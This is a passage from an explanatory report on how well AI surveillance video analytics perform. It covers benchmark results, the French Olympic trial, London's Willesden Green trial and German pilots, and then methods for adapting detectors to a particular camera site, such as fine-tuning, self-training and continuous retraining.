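**Viewpoint.** The clearest evidence comes from gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk. Nguyen and colleagues include results for AerialGait, a dataset of people filmed both from the ground and from drones at 3 to 20 metres. One method identified 97.3% of walkers when both recordings came from the ground, 84.9% when both came from the air, and 76.0% when matching an aerial recording to a ground one. Distance and motion blur change along with the angle, so viewpoint may not explain the whole difference. On another dataset, a method that identified 88.9% of people at vertical angles of 30 to 60 degrees identified 34.3% at 60 to 80 degrees. A different method, designed for steep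 views, identified 81.0% in that steeper range, so much of this loss is avoidable.

**Image quality.** *OD-VIRAT* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2025) turns 260 of VIRAT's 329 videos into a benchmark for object detectors. The full version has 599,996 images and 8.7 million boxes around people, cars, other vehicles, bicycles and carried objects. Like VIRAT, it mixes acted and spontaneous behaviour. All ten scenes appear in the training set, so an ordinary OD-VIRAT score does not measure performance on a new camera. But using the same scenes makes the benchmark useful for studying image quality, because everything else can be held constant.

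The team trained detectors on a smaller version of the dataset, then digitally added noise, motion blur, snow or rubber-sheet distortion to the test images. The best detector's mean average precision (average precision across the object classes) fell from 75.0 to 49.0. It fell from 64.9 to 30.7 for small objects but only from 97.5 to 87.0 for large ones, so poor image quality does more harm when objects are far from the camera. The lower scores are averages over all four effects at five strengths, and real cameras do not produce rubber-sheet distortion, so the size of the drop is specific to this test.

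There is much less evidence on the effect of lighting alone. OD-VIRAT contains only daytime scenes, and Hasan and colleagues used only the daytime part of EuroCity Persons. Paul and colleagues came closest with their experiments on motionless scenes, but they did not compare day with night.

**Background.** Rashidi attributes the collapse in anomaly detection largely to background. This is plausible because the detector embeds whole frames, and most of each embedding describes things other than people, but no experiment in the audit changed only the background. The ActEV results also fit this explanation. Argus++ first finds people and vehicles, crops the video around them, and discards crops with little movement. It lost accuracy at the unknown facility but still found nearly half of the activities. The two tests differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that cropping helps.

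Precision depends heavily on how common anomalies are, as in the earlier example of a site with 1,000 cameras, though AUC mathematically does not. The share of anomalous frames in Rashidi's test sets ranges from 5.9% in ShanghaiTech to 82% in Ped2. If a detector catches 90% of anomalous frames and wrongly flags 73% of normal ones, as Rashidi's typically did on familiar scenes, 85% of its flags would be correct with Ped2's mix of frames and 7% with ShanghaiTech's.

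## What have trials on working cameras found?

In trials on working cameras, the software was fairly good at simple spatial tasks, such as noticing a person in a closed area. It was much worse at judging what an object was or what someone was doing. None of the trials properly measured how many real events the software missed.

The best-documented trial took place in France around the 2024 Olympics. A law of May 2023 allowed the police, the fire services and the security staff of the transport operators SNCF and RATP to use video analytics at large public events until 31 March 2025. The software could look for eight things: intrusions, movement in the wrong direction, dense crowds, sudden crowd movements, abandoned objects, weapons, fires and people who had fallen. The law banned face recognition.

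The Comité d'évaluation counted 33 events between April and December 2024, in about 70 places with about 800 cameras. The camera total is the sum of the most cameras each user ran in a single test: 300 each for SNCF and RATP, about 190 for the Paris police and 17 for the city of Cannes. RATP switched its 300 video streams between stations and used 830 different cameras during the Olympics alone.

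To help choose the suppliers, the national measurement laboratory tested five competing products in two rounds, on footage that the interior ministry had made for the tests. By the committee's figures, detection performance in those tests counted for about 22% of a bid's total mark, and price for 40%. Wintics, a French company, supplied the Paris police, SNCF and RATP, so the trial results mostly describe its product. Videtics supplied Cannes, and nobody used the third winner, ChapsVision.

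Technicians then set the zones and limits camera by camera, ran the software on live video without acting on its alerts, and adjusted the settings. At first, SNCF spent nearly two weeks on this before each event. Cannes had four days before its film festival, because an interior ministry representative had to attend.

The users either excluded cameras that could zoom or turn, or locked them in place, because any movement would misalign the detection zones. Most of the 997 cameras in Cannes can move. The trial therefore gives little idea of how the software would perform across a whole town's existing network.

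### How many alerts were correct

The table shows the counts users reported for each type of event. A "confirmed" alert is one where the user judged that the software read the scene correctly, even if the alert had no practical use. The SNCF figures cover six events over 56 days.

| Event | User and period | Alerts | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | SNCF, six events | 893 | 660 | 74% |
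| Intrusion | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
| Wrong-way movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 359 | 90% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 305 | 88% |
| Crowd density | SNCF, six events | 28 | 28 | 100% |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Crowd movement | SNCF, six events | 2 | 1 | 50% |
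| Abandoned objects | SNCF, six events | 629 | 206 | 33% |
| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 42 | 22% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 4 | 57% |

The users produced these figures themselves. The committee had an independent chairman and included members of parliament and outside experts, but also representatives of the police, SNCF and RATP. Its members visited control rooms and questioned operators, but they did not count the alerts themselves. The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying their officers were not yet familiar enough with the software.

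Unless SNCF changed its definition of a correct alert, at least one of its figures looks wrong. It reported that more than 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct. Given its other counts, that would require at least 685 correct intrusion alerts during the Olympics alone, but SNCF reported only 660 across all six events.

Few of the confirmed alerts mattered to the people receiving them. During the Olympics, RATP confirmed 1,569 alerts and passed 14 to its security control room. SNCF received 270 abandoned-object alerts in the same period and confirmed 102, but 81 of those concerned cleaning equipment, which left 21 worth checking, or about one in 13 of the alerts received. The Paris police did better during the Paralympics, when 55 of 431 alerts led the control room to act.

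Alerts rarely led to anyone being sent to the scene. The committee lists seven interventions by SNCF and one by the Paris police, nearly all for intrusions. RATP recorded 62 cases that needed a further check, some of which led to interventions. The numbers were low partly because police, soldiers and volunteers already filled most of the sites. The software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue, where it monitored a large, mostly empty area across the river that patrols could reach quickly.

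At the Cannes film festival in May, the trial's 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, about one every 30 seconds. One officer was on duty at a time. The officers dealt with 25,639 of the alerts, none of which required anyone to go to the scene, and did not deal with the other 11,555. SNCF averaged about 28 alerts a day from up to 300 cameras, so a trial's alert count depends heavily on how its users configure the software.

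### Errors of the model

Some errors came from the model itself, which confused things that looked alike. During the Olympics, 94 of SNCF's 168 false alerts for abandoned objects involved station furniture, and another 35 involved reflections, puddles or light. The software also labelled people who were sitting still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects. Sometimes it failed to detect a bag's owner because they were sitting down or their clothes matched the wall.

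The software could also miss a bag that had been abandoned. It was not allowed to identify people, so it could not tell the owner from a stranger who stopped beside the bag. Luggage detection worked best when the area around the bag was empty, which is unusual in a busy station. Even with a more accurate detector, the system would still need some way to link a bag to the person who left it.

The Paris police dropped detection of people on the ground after the initial set-up because it worked poorly. Their software confused a person with any object of similar size. In Cannes, the software once mistook the pavement for a person. Even a correct detection could not show whether someone had fallen or chosen to lie down. Fire detection in both products reacted to car lights, police beacons, illuminated signs, and sunlight reflected off fountains at dawn and dusk.

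Only Cannes tested weapon detection, because Wintics did not think its own weapon detection was good enough. At the film festival, an outstretched arm or someone scratching their nose could set off an alert, while the software missed some police officers' guns, especially those carried close to the body. By the Christmas market, it was detecting soldiers' rifles and toy pistols. Only one of its alerts sent officers to the scene, where they found an unsharpened katana won at the funfair. Bag straps and pushchairs still caused false alerts.

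Crowd movement is also hard to define. The software sometimes flagged people who were walking in the same direction at an ordinary pace. The Paris police and SNCF had only four alerts between them, too few to judge whether the software could recognise a panic.

### Errors of camera placement and conditions

Distance mattered for nearly every task. The committee found that the closer the camera was, the fewer false alerts the software raised. The police had mounted many of their temporary cameras high up, and the software performed poorly at counting people who stood close together. It also performed poorly when a camera was too close to the crowd, because whole bodies were no longer visible.

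Results were better in station corridors than in open spaces. This may be partly because RATP's cameras usually hang no higher than 2.7 metres, though corridors also have steadier light and no weather. The committee partly credits lower cameras for the better weapon detection at the Cannes Christmas market, but the city had also improved the settings by then, so the effect of the cameras alone cannot be determined.

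Weather and darkness caused errors too. Technicians had set up the software in fine weather, and when heavy rain fell at the start of the Olympics, users had to switch some cameras off for a time. At the Gare du Nord, puddles and temporary furniture added after the set-up caused false abandoned-object alerts. The software could work at night with infrared, but much less effectively, which is a drawback for intrusion detection because most trespassing on railway tracks happens at night.

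At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software also flagged animals, insects and moving branches as intruders. These are partly model errors, since a person could tell a moth from a trespasser. But camera placement affects how often they occur, because a camera facing a wooded river bank will record many more moths and branches than one in a corridor.

### Errors of settings

Poorly drawn zones caused many of the early false alerts, including those where a person on a platform appeared to be standing on the track. SNCF also had trouble excluding trains from its zones, so the software counted passengers getting on and off as intruders. During the Nice–Cannes marathon, the permitted direction of travel was set backwards in the software, and the supplier did not fix it before the race ended. At a music awards ceremony, Cannes drew unsuitable zones because it had not coordinated well enough with the organisers.

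Better settings appear to have greatly reduced SNCF's share of false alerts. During 23 days of set-up before the Games, 437 of its 662 alerts (66%) were false. In operation, the share fell to about 42%. SNCF did not retrain the model on the trial footage, because French rules did not allow it to collect footage for that purpose. However, suppliers installed some updates based on users' feedback, and the stations and events also changed, so settings may not account for the whole improvement.

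Users could also reduce false alerts by setting higher alert thresholds. Many set the crowd-density alert to trigger only when more than ten people were packed at more than five per square metre. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it got none during the Olympics. Cannes raised its alert thresholds after its film festival to reduce its officers' workload. These choices may have lowered recall, and the high shares of confirmed density alerts in the table apply only to extreme crowding.

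### Why recall remained unknown

The committee repeatedly asked users to check video samples for missed events. It would also have liked staff to act out intrusions or leave bags to test whether the software reacted. Users did little of this, and blamed a lack of time and staff.

SNCF searched its incident log but found no relevant incident that had happened in front of a camera set up to detect it. Crowding occurred at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July, but none of the cameras set to measure density had a view of it, so it would not count as a missed event in a test of the model, though a traveller might reasonably call it one.

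The committee made one successful check itself, at Vaires-sur-Marne. The software had detected two police patrols entering a closed area, and the committee asked whether any others had entered that day. None had, so the software had found both. This is encouraging, but two patrols are far too few to establish a recall figure.

In *Rapport d'information*, their 2025 report to the French Senate, Dumont and de La Gontrie add that SNCF had designed a measure of recall before the trial but never used it. It would have required staged events or a comparison with known incidents, and SNCF said the conditions and tight schedule allowed neither. This was a missed opportunity, because leaving 50 suitcases around a station would have cost little compared with the roughly €0.9 million spent on the trial.

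### What France decided

The two senators concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it. All the users wanted to continue, and so did five of the six SNCF video operators in an internal survey. One Paris police operator, however, told the committee that the technology was perhaps the future but not the present.

The Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), a summary of the senators' report, recommended a longer trial. It proposed allowing the software to be used outside major events, in clearly defined high-risk areas, and giving users more say over their supplier and settings. These changes could fix two weaknesses of the first trial, since most events had lasted only a day or two and SNCF had wanted to compare several products. But a longer trial would produce a recall figure only if users also staged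 events or searched recordings for events the software missed.

Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a bill on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it had no connection to the bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) recounts. The government's bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics then set a new end date of 31 December 2027. Guitton, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *Amendement N° CL45*, proposed ending the trial a year earlier, but their amendment failed.

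The law already included the 2027 date when some deputies sought a further extension. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale aimed to restore part of another bill that would have continued the trial until 31 December 2030. A similar amendment there called the system operationally useful. The 2024 results support that description for detecting intrusions in places with few staff, but hardly for detecting fires or people lying on the ground.

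### One station in London

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, carried out a smaller but longer trial at Willesden Green station from October 2022 to September 2023. TfL's technology department ran the trial with the telecoms company Virgin Media O2 and wrote the final review, *Smart Stations*. There was no outside committee like the French one.

The station's analogue cameras were about 20 years old, and TfL neither moved nor replaced them. The software looked for a much wider range of events than in France, including fare evasion, people lingering near the platform edge, wheelchair users, litter and weapons. Before launching each alert, staff acted out the behaviour at the station to train and test the models. For the weapons alert, a police firearms officer posed with a handgun and a machete outside opening hours.

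The system generated over 44,000 alerts. It closed about 25,000 of them automatically and sent more than 19,000 to station supervisors, an average of 55 a day. The main counts were:

| Type of alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Fare evasion | More than 26,000 |
| Unauthorised access | Slightly over 7,000 |
| Person over the yellow line | 2,194 |
| Person on a bench for over ten minutes | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bicycles and e-scooters | 644 |
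| Person stranded at the gates or stairs | 127 |
| Unattended items | 76 |
| Raised arms | 66 |
| Wheelchairs | 59 |
| Weapons | 6 |

These totals include the staged events. TfL had no reported weapon incidents, so the six weapon alerts probably all came from its own tests. Supervisors could mark each alert as valid or invalid, but the review reports only that they acknowledged over 60% of them, not how many they marked invalid. The trial therefore has no published precision to compare with the French figures.

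The clearest problem with training data concerned aggression. TfL wanted to detect aggressive acts but gave up, partly because of the training data the model would have needed. It switched to detecting raised arms, reasoning that people often raise their arms during a confrontation and that threatened staff could use the gesture to call for help. But according to a French interior ministry note that the Comité d'évaluation reproduces, passengers set off the alert several times just by lifting an arm.

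The software also could not reliably distinguish unfolded bicycles from other bicycles, or e-scooters from children's scooters. After several months of false alerts, TfL switched off both the bicycle and scooter detectors. More labelled examples might have helped, but the review does not say whether the team tried this.

Children also caused errors at the ticket gates. The system correctly detected two people going through together, but they were often a parent and child, and these alerts peaked at school travel times. The team marked the alerts as invalid and set the system to ignore anyone shorter than the gate. This was a quick fix, but the system will also ignore short people who really are evading the fare.

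Some alerts were accurate but useless. Train drivers often crossed a monitored gate at the end of the platform when a train terminated at the station, and every crossing raised an alert, so TfL eventually stopped monitoring that gate. The litter detector was also very accurate and picked up even newspapers and paper cups, but it annoyed staff so much that TfL turned it off.

The old cameras' poor image quality also forced technicians to restrict most detectors to small areas of the picture, and the system was unlikely to detect anything outside them. Direct sunlight and shadows across the benches caused errors too. At other times the equipment failed altogether. Once, an encoder sent about 4 million frames in ten minutes instead of the expected 330,000, which overloaded the computer and stopped the analysis. A supervisor could mistake a stopped system for one that was working but had detected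 nothing.

The fare-evasion detector is the part of the trial most relevant to training on real footage. Staff watched several hours of the station's recordings, noted incidents the software had missed, and used them to retrain it. TfL says this led to a "huge increase" in alerts. That suggests the detector began to find more real incidents, but TfL did not publish how many it missed before and after retraining, or how the number of false alerts changed. TfL also cited the detector's high accuracy as a reason to close the alerts automatically, so staff did not check each one.

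### Behaviour recognition in Mannheim and Hamburg

Two German cities have tried the harder task of recognising suspicious behaviour. According to the interior ministry note in the Comité d'évaluation's report, Mannheim began its pilot at the end of 2018, and Hamburg followed with a three-month test in Hansaplatz square in July 2023. The software looks for patterns of behaviour that typically indicate a crime, and does not recognise faces.

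The French results are a poor guide to how well behaviour analysis works, because the French software was not allowed to do it. Software can detect that someone has crossed a line from their position alone, but to tell a punch from a hug it must analyse how two people move together. Recordings of real assaults are also scarce, even where German police-data rules let developers use them.

Hamburg's test reportedly produced eleven relevant incidents, or about one every eight days. The ministry's note gives no alert or error counts for either city, so precision and recall cannot be estimated from it. It also does not name anyone who evaluated the software.

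## Why does training on real footage help, and by how much?

Training on real footage helps because models work best on images like those they learned from. The gain depends mostly on how poorly the earlier training data matched the site. In a 2025 test on city cameras in India, training on real footage improved car detection only slightly but more than doubled the average score for trucks.

An overall figure can hide where the gain occurs. Suppose it rains at night for 20% of the time a camera is running, and the software's recall is 55% in those conditions and 95% otherwise. If events are equally likely at all times, overall recall is:

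0.20 × 55% + 0.80 × 95% = 87%

If training on footage of rainy nights raises recall on those nights from 55% to 85%, overall recall rises only six points, to 93%, but the software misses 15% of rainy-night events instead of 45%. The overall gain also depends on how many intrusions happen on rainy nights. If half of them do, the same training raises overall recall from 75% to 90%.

### What real footage adds

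Real recordings capture a site's conditions acting together. On a wet night, the camera raises its gain, raindrops reflect light from the infrared lamps, and the encoder discards detail from distant figures. A developer can simulate each effect separately but has to guess how they interact.

A large amount of footage may still contain little variety. The large version of OD-VIRAT uses every frame of its source videos, which run at 25 to 30 frames a second, while the small version uses one frame in 30. Ullah and colleagues explain that the small version still covers all ten scenes. The extra frames in the large version mostly show the same cars and people a fraction of a second later.

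Site recordings also supply hard negatives, which are harmless images that the model wrongly flags. Staff run the model on ordinary video, mark the false alerts, and add those images to the training set with the correct label. In SNCF's trial, station furniture, reflections, puddles and light caused 129 of the 168 false abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics. If retraining had removed all 129 without losing any correct alerts, the share of correct alerts would have risen from 38% to 72%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a model that learns to ignore grey boxes beside a pillar may also ignore a grey suitcase there.

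Hard negatives don't help with missed events. Someone has to find those by watching the recordings, as staff did at Willesden Green.

Footage from many cameras can also remove shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right label in the training data but not elsewhere. If the actors in a staged dataset always loiter beside the same wall, a model can learn to flag the wall. Rashidi suspected that anomaly detectors were relying on the background in a similar way when their performance fell to chance in new scenes. Footage from a single camera can make the problem worse, because the model can come to rely on a background that never changes.

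Some of the benefit needs no retraining at all, because staff can use local recordings to set the alert threshold. Staff can also correct the model's scores for how rare events are at the site. Odds are the chance that an event is real divided by the chance that it isn't. If p is the share of cases that contain an event, then:

odds at the site = odds from the score × [p_site ÷ (1 − p_site)] ÷ [p_train ÷ (1 − p_train)]

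Suppose half the training clips show an event, and the model gives a new clip a 99% chance of showing one, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one clip in 10,000 at the site shows an event, the odds fall to about 1 to 100, so the alert is almost certainly false. This calculation assumes that the scores were accurate on the training mix and that events look the same at the site as in training, which is often untrue.

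A more practical method is to run the software silently for a few weeks and choose a threshold that gives a tolerable number of false alerts. This needs only uneventful video, which every site has, but it does not show how many real events the new threshold misses. SNCF's share of false alerts fell by about a third without any retraining on site footage, so a before-and-after comparison that changes both the model and the settings can overstate the benefit of the training.

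### A limit on the error at a new site

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model from one setting can perform in another. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers:

error at the new site ≤ error at the old site + ½d + λ

Here d is a distance between the two sites' images, from 0 to 2, counting only differences that the chosen type of model can detect. The joint error, λ, is the lowest total error on both sites that any single model of that type could achieve. The full version adds a term for the uncertainty in estimating d, which shrinks with more images.

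Developers can estimate d without labelling any people or events. They train a classifier to tell which site each image came from. If it gets a share e₁ of the old site's images wrong and a share e₂ of the new site's, then roughly:

d = 2 × (1 − e₁ − e₂)

A classifier can easily tell two fixed cameras apart by their backgrounds. If it assigns 10% of each camera's images to the wrong camera, d is 1.6, and the formula's upper limit on a person detector's error at the new site is at least 80%. The detector might still work well there, with an error far below that limit, because people look much the same in front of either background.

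The theorem also doesn't guarantee that making the two sites' images more alike will help, because λ may be large. For example, someone lying on the ground should trigger an alert on a railway platform but not in a park. A model without information about the location cannot be right in both places, however much footage it trains on. Measuring λ requires labelled images from both sites. The theorem also assumes that images arrive at random from a fixed distribution, and an attacker who chooses what the camera films breaks that assumption.

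Developers often have many labelled images from elsewhere and a few from the site. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises a weighted error:

α × (error on site images) + (1 − α) × (error on other images)

Setting α to 1 uses only the site's images, which are relevant but may be too few, while setting it to 0 ignores them. The best value depends on d and on how many images of each kind there are. In the paper's test on classifying the sentiment of text, intermediate values worked better than using either source alone or weighting every example equally.

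### Fine-tuning with human labels

Supervised fine-tuning usually starts from a model that has already learned to recognise common objects from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. Developers sample frames from working cameras, have people draw and label boxes around the objects, and train the model further on the labelled frames. They then compare the old and new versions on images kept out of training.

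In *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models*, Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2025) trained six detectors on 80% of a set of 26,646 images from about 2,800 police cameras in Bengaluru, then tested them on 400 other images that experts had labelled. The table gives average precision before and after fine-tuning for the three vehicle classes they could compare. Each score is an average over ten standards for how closely a box must fit the object, from 50% to 95% overlap.

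| Detector | Cars | Buses | Trucks | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-X | 0.649 → 0.729 | 0.251 → 0.617 | 0.310 → 0.666 | 0.403 → 0.671 |
| RT-DETR-S | 0.627 → 0.708 | 0.197 → 0.597 | 0.166 → 0.627 | 0.330 → 0.644 |
| DAMO-YOLO-L | 0.648 → 0.647 | 0.311 → 0.562 | 0.219 → 0.596 | 0.392 → 0.602 |
| DAMO-YOLO-T | 0.565 → 0.617 | 0.206 → 0.530 | 0.100 → 0.518 | 0.290 → 0.555 |
| YOLO11X | 0.558 → 0.582 | 0.319 → 0.354 | 0.294 → 0.488 | 0.390 → 0.474 |
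| YOLO11S | 0.540 → 0.570 | 0.226 → 0.258 | 0.150 → 0.460 | 0.306 → 0.429 |

Across the six detectors, the average gain was 0.04 for cars, 0.23 for buses and 0.35 for trucks. Sharma and colleagues argue that buses and trucks gained more because they look most different from above. Part of the gain may also come from the detectors learning the Bengaluru dataset's vehicle definitions during fine-tuning. COCO has no class for a light goods vehicle, so a detector trained on COCO may reasonably call one a truck, and the Bengaluru test could count that as an error.

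The team held out individual images for testing rather than whole cameras, so the scores do not measure how well the detectors would work at an unfamiliar junction. All the images come from a 25-day period in February, between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., so they include no night scenes and little seasonal variety.

About 565 students labelled images in a five-week competition, and the published images come from its first week. To avoid wasting effort on easy images, the team ran several detectors on a large pool and chose the images on which their vehicle counts differed most. The students started from boxes drawn by a detector that the team had fine-tuned on about 2,700 expert-labelled images, and they left about 83% of the annotations unchanged. On average, five students checked each image. Together they produced 1.8 million box annotations, which a majority vote reduced to about 316,000.

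Much smaller sets can also help. In *RailSafeNet* (2025), a project on tram safety, fine-tuning a YOLOv8 detector on a rail dataset raised its mean average precision at 50% overlap from 0.667 to 0.756. The dataset had only 417 relevant labels (234 people, 172 cars and 11 trucks). The score for people rose from 0.723 to 0.814. But the dataset shows rail scenes rather than surveillance views, and 11 trucks are too few to support a conclusion about trucks.

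Computing is usually the smaller expense. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), fine-tuning a detector took about one to two hours on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card. That is short enough for a developer to repeat the training whenever new labels arrive.

### Letting the detector label its own video

Self-training replaces most human labels with the detector's own output. The detector runs on unlabelled video from the new camera, and its most confident boxes become the labels for retraining it. The process may then repeat with the retrained detector.

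Researchers have worked for more than a decade on adapting detectors to individual cameras with few or no manual labels, because labelling footage from every camera by hand is impractical. Gaidon and Zen (2014), in *Self-Learning Camera*, built a detector that kept updating itself from a video stream without any labels from that stream. *Learning Scene-specific Object Detectors Based on a Generative-Discriminative Model with Minimal Supervision* (2016) asked the user to mark a few boxes in the first frame, where earlier methods needed several hundred labelled samples. *Self-learning Scene-specific Pedestrian Detectors using a Progressive Latent Model* (2016) used motion instead, starting from video in which most of the moving objects were pedestrians.

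The drawback of training on boxes the detector is confident about is that they show what it can already recognise. A tracker can add harder examples. If the detector finds someone easily, loses them for four frames behind a lamp post, and then finds them again, the tracker can fill in the four missing boxes. The detector then learns from those frames what a partly hidden person looks like.

*Automatic adaptation of object detectors to new domains using self-training* (2019) used this approach to adapt a face detector from web photographs to surveillance video, and a pedestrian detector from clear daytime scenes to rain, fog and night. The tracker's examples and "soft" labels both helped. A soft label records the system's confidence, for example 0.7 for a probable person, so a doubtful box has less influence than a certain one.

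### Adjusting a model while it runs

Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, without human labels and often without storing video. One version updates the network's normalisation, a step that rescales its internal values:

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and spread of the value x in the training data. After dark, the mean and spread of x can shift so far that later layers receive numbers outside their usual range. Recalculating μ and σ from recent frames can correct this quickly. But recent frames from one fixed camera are very similar, so statistics calculated from an empty car park may work badly when a crowd arrives.

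Another version adjusts a small part of the network to make its answers more decisive. It minimises entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. With two classes and natural logarithms, the entropy H is 0.69 for a 50–50 answer and 0.33 for a 90–10 answer. Lower entropy means more confidence, but not necessarily more accuracy. For example, the score for a half-hidden person could fall from 45% to 10%, making the model more confident in the wrong answer.

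An adjustment for one condition can also reduce accuracy in another. For example, a system that has adapted to fog may do worse on video from a camera with a dirty lens. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on artificially degraded photographs and driving scenes, so it is unclear how much they would help a fixed security camera.

### Continuous retraining

Continuous retraining repeats self-training for as long as the system runs. It is meant to cope with data drift, the change in live video over time, and to let operators use small models, which are cheaper to run than large ones. *RECL* (Khani, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2023) estimated that a cloud service would charge about $1,100 a month to run a large detector on one video stream at 30 frames per second. At that rate, a site with 1,000 cameras would pay $1.1 million a month.

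The camera sends a sample of recent frames to a server, where a large "teacher" model labels them. The server fine-tunes the camera's small "student" model on those labels and sends back the new version. Running the teacher on only a few frames saves computing. In one set-up, the teacher, YOLO11x, needed about 30 times as much computing per frame as the student, YOLO11n.

One server often has to analyse live video and retrain models at the same time. Retraining takes computing power away from live analysis, so accuracy may drop now in return for a better model later. *Ekya* (Bhardwaj, Xia and colleagues, 2022) presents a scheduler that balances the two, using small trials to find which cameras' models would benefit most from retraining. The paper reports an accuracy gain 29% higher than with a baseline scheduler, which needed four times as many graphics processors to match Ekya's accuracy.

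The computing power needed for retraining grows quickly with the number of cameras. Khani and colleagues found that retraining took 70% to 90% of the computing power in such systems. When four times as many cameras shared the same processors, object detection accuracy fell by 40%. Retraining can also be too slow for a sudden change. In their example, a car with a camera drove into a tunnel, and accuracy took about 80 seconds to recover. Switching to a stored model that already suited tunnels would have taken about 20 seconds. Fixed cameras also go through predictable changes, such as the switch to infrared at dusk, so an operator could keep a night model ready.

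More recent systems reduce the computation needed for retraining by sharing it across cameras. *ECCO* (He, Kossmann and colleagues, 2025) groups cameras whose video is changing in similar ways and retrains one model for each group. With three drones flying together, a shared model on one graphics processor did about as well as three separate models on three. In wider tests, ECCO improved accuracy by 6.7% to 18.1% with the same resources, or supported 3.3 times as many cameras at the same accuracy. Grouping creates a fairness problem, because improving a group of four cameras raises the overall average more than improving a single camera. ECCO therefore also gives weight to the group with the lowest accuracy.

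Ramanujam, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembrall*, studied small devices such as those on drones and dashboards. On one of these, Ekya spent 84% of its time retraining, and median accuracy was 60% lower than on a full-size server card. Their system keeps a general base model in memory and makes a specialised copy for each new scene. This cut the resources needed for retraining by a factor of 2.8 to 10 and raised median accuracy by 18% to 45% compared with Ekya and RECL.

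These headline figures compare one retraining system with another, so they do not show how much accuracy retraining adds over leaving the model alone. Microsoft's *Don't let data drift derail edge compute machine learning models* comes closer, reporting that the accuracy of specialised models drops by as much as 22% in the field. But that figure is the worst case, and Microsoft helped develop Ekya. A YOLOv3 model labelled the 101 hours of traffic video that accompany Ekya's code, so accuracy measured against those labels is agreement with YOLOv3, including its mistakes.

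Some researchers now want to avoid retraining on the device altogether. *DIALER* (2026) argues that retraining on a fixed schedule wastes computing power when little has changed, while waiting for signs of drift requires constant monitoring.

### How retraining can make a model worse

Training a model on new conditions can make it worse in old ones, a problem called forgetting. In the earlier example, footage of rainy nights raised overall recall from 87% to 93%. If the same training lowered recall in all other conditions from 95% to 87.5%, overall recall would fall back to 87%. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing older images into each round of training, which means setting α below 1. They also need to retest the model in the old conditions, or they may not notice the loss until those conditions return.

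A model may also overfit to one site's lighting, layout and objects, then fail when somebody moves the camera or builds a wall. Ramanujam and colleagues found that a general base model was usually a closer starting point for a new scene than the model specialised for the previous one. They suggest that the specialised model must first unlearn details of the old scene. A vendor that sends the same model to thousands of sites cannot accept this risk, though a shop with one camera may.

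Self-training can also reinforce a detector's mistakes. *Custom Object Detection via Multi-Camera Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) notes that detectors tend to be right when they are confident but miss many objects. Suppose a detector finds 70% of people on rainy nights, and half of those detections are confident enough to serve as labels, so only 35% of people are labelled. If training treats everything unlabelled as background, the other 65% become examples of background, and the next version may miss even more people.

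The 2021 paper's method also trains on the uncertain boxes, but uses them only for the network's early layers, which tolerate errors better. A tracker or a larger teacher can also supply some of the missing labels, but neither removes errors that the teacher makes consistently, such as overlooking people under umbrellas. Human checking helps less if reviewers mostly approve what the software drew. In Bengaluru, only about 1.3% of the annotations were boxes that students had added themselves. The detector may have missed very little, or the students may have overlooked the same vehicles it did. Attackers can exploit the same feedback loop by poisoning the data.

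### Does broad training prepare a model for new conditions?

A vendor could avoid site-by-site training if one model were robust enough for every site. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested this kind of robustness in 204 image classifiers. Of these, 86 used a method intended to make them robust, and 30 had trained on far more data than the others. They compared each classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set, with its accuracy on unmodified images from other sources, including video frames.

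Accuracy on new images is a misleading measure of robustness, because a better model usually scores higher everywhere. The team therefore measured "effective robustness":

ρ = accuracy on the new images − accuracy expected from the standard score

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the new images minus the accuracy expected of it, which is estimated from ordinary models with the same standard test score. If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test typically score 68% on the new images, a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 70% on the new images has an effective robustness of 2 points.

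Most of the methods gave no benefit on the new images. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but it helped unevenly. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the standard test, a model trained on 300 million extra images reduced the accuracy drop only from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model trained on the same images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, slightly worse than an ordinary model. Training on more or fewer ImageNet images changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

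Robustness to artificial changes was a poor predictor of robustness to photographs from a new source. Across the models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to added blur, noise and simulated weather, and −0.05, practically zero, with robustness to adversarial attacks. This is probably because artificial changes alter the pixels of a familiar photograph, while a new source also changes the objects, angles and surroundings. For example, a model that copes with blur may still not recognise a bus seen from above.

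Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks generated against it, made models' answers steadier across nearly identical video frames than their standard accuracy predicted, by an average of 6.7 points on one video test. But these models were less accurate to begin with, and their accuracy on the worst frames of the same test was still 8.5 points lower than that of comparable ordinary models. Steadier detections are little use to a surveillance operator if the detector misses more people overall.

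Taori and colleagues excluded fine-tuning on images from the new source, so their results are not evidence against training on site footage. The results do weaken a vendor's claim that simulated rain and noise have made a model ready for any camera. But the study covers only whole-image classifiers from 2020 or earlier, and newer models trained on much broader data may transfer better.

### General models and synthetic video

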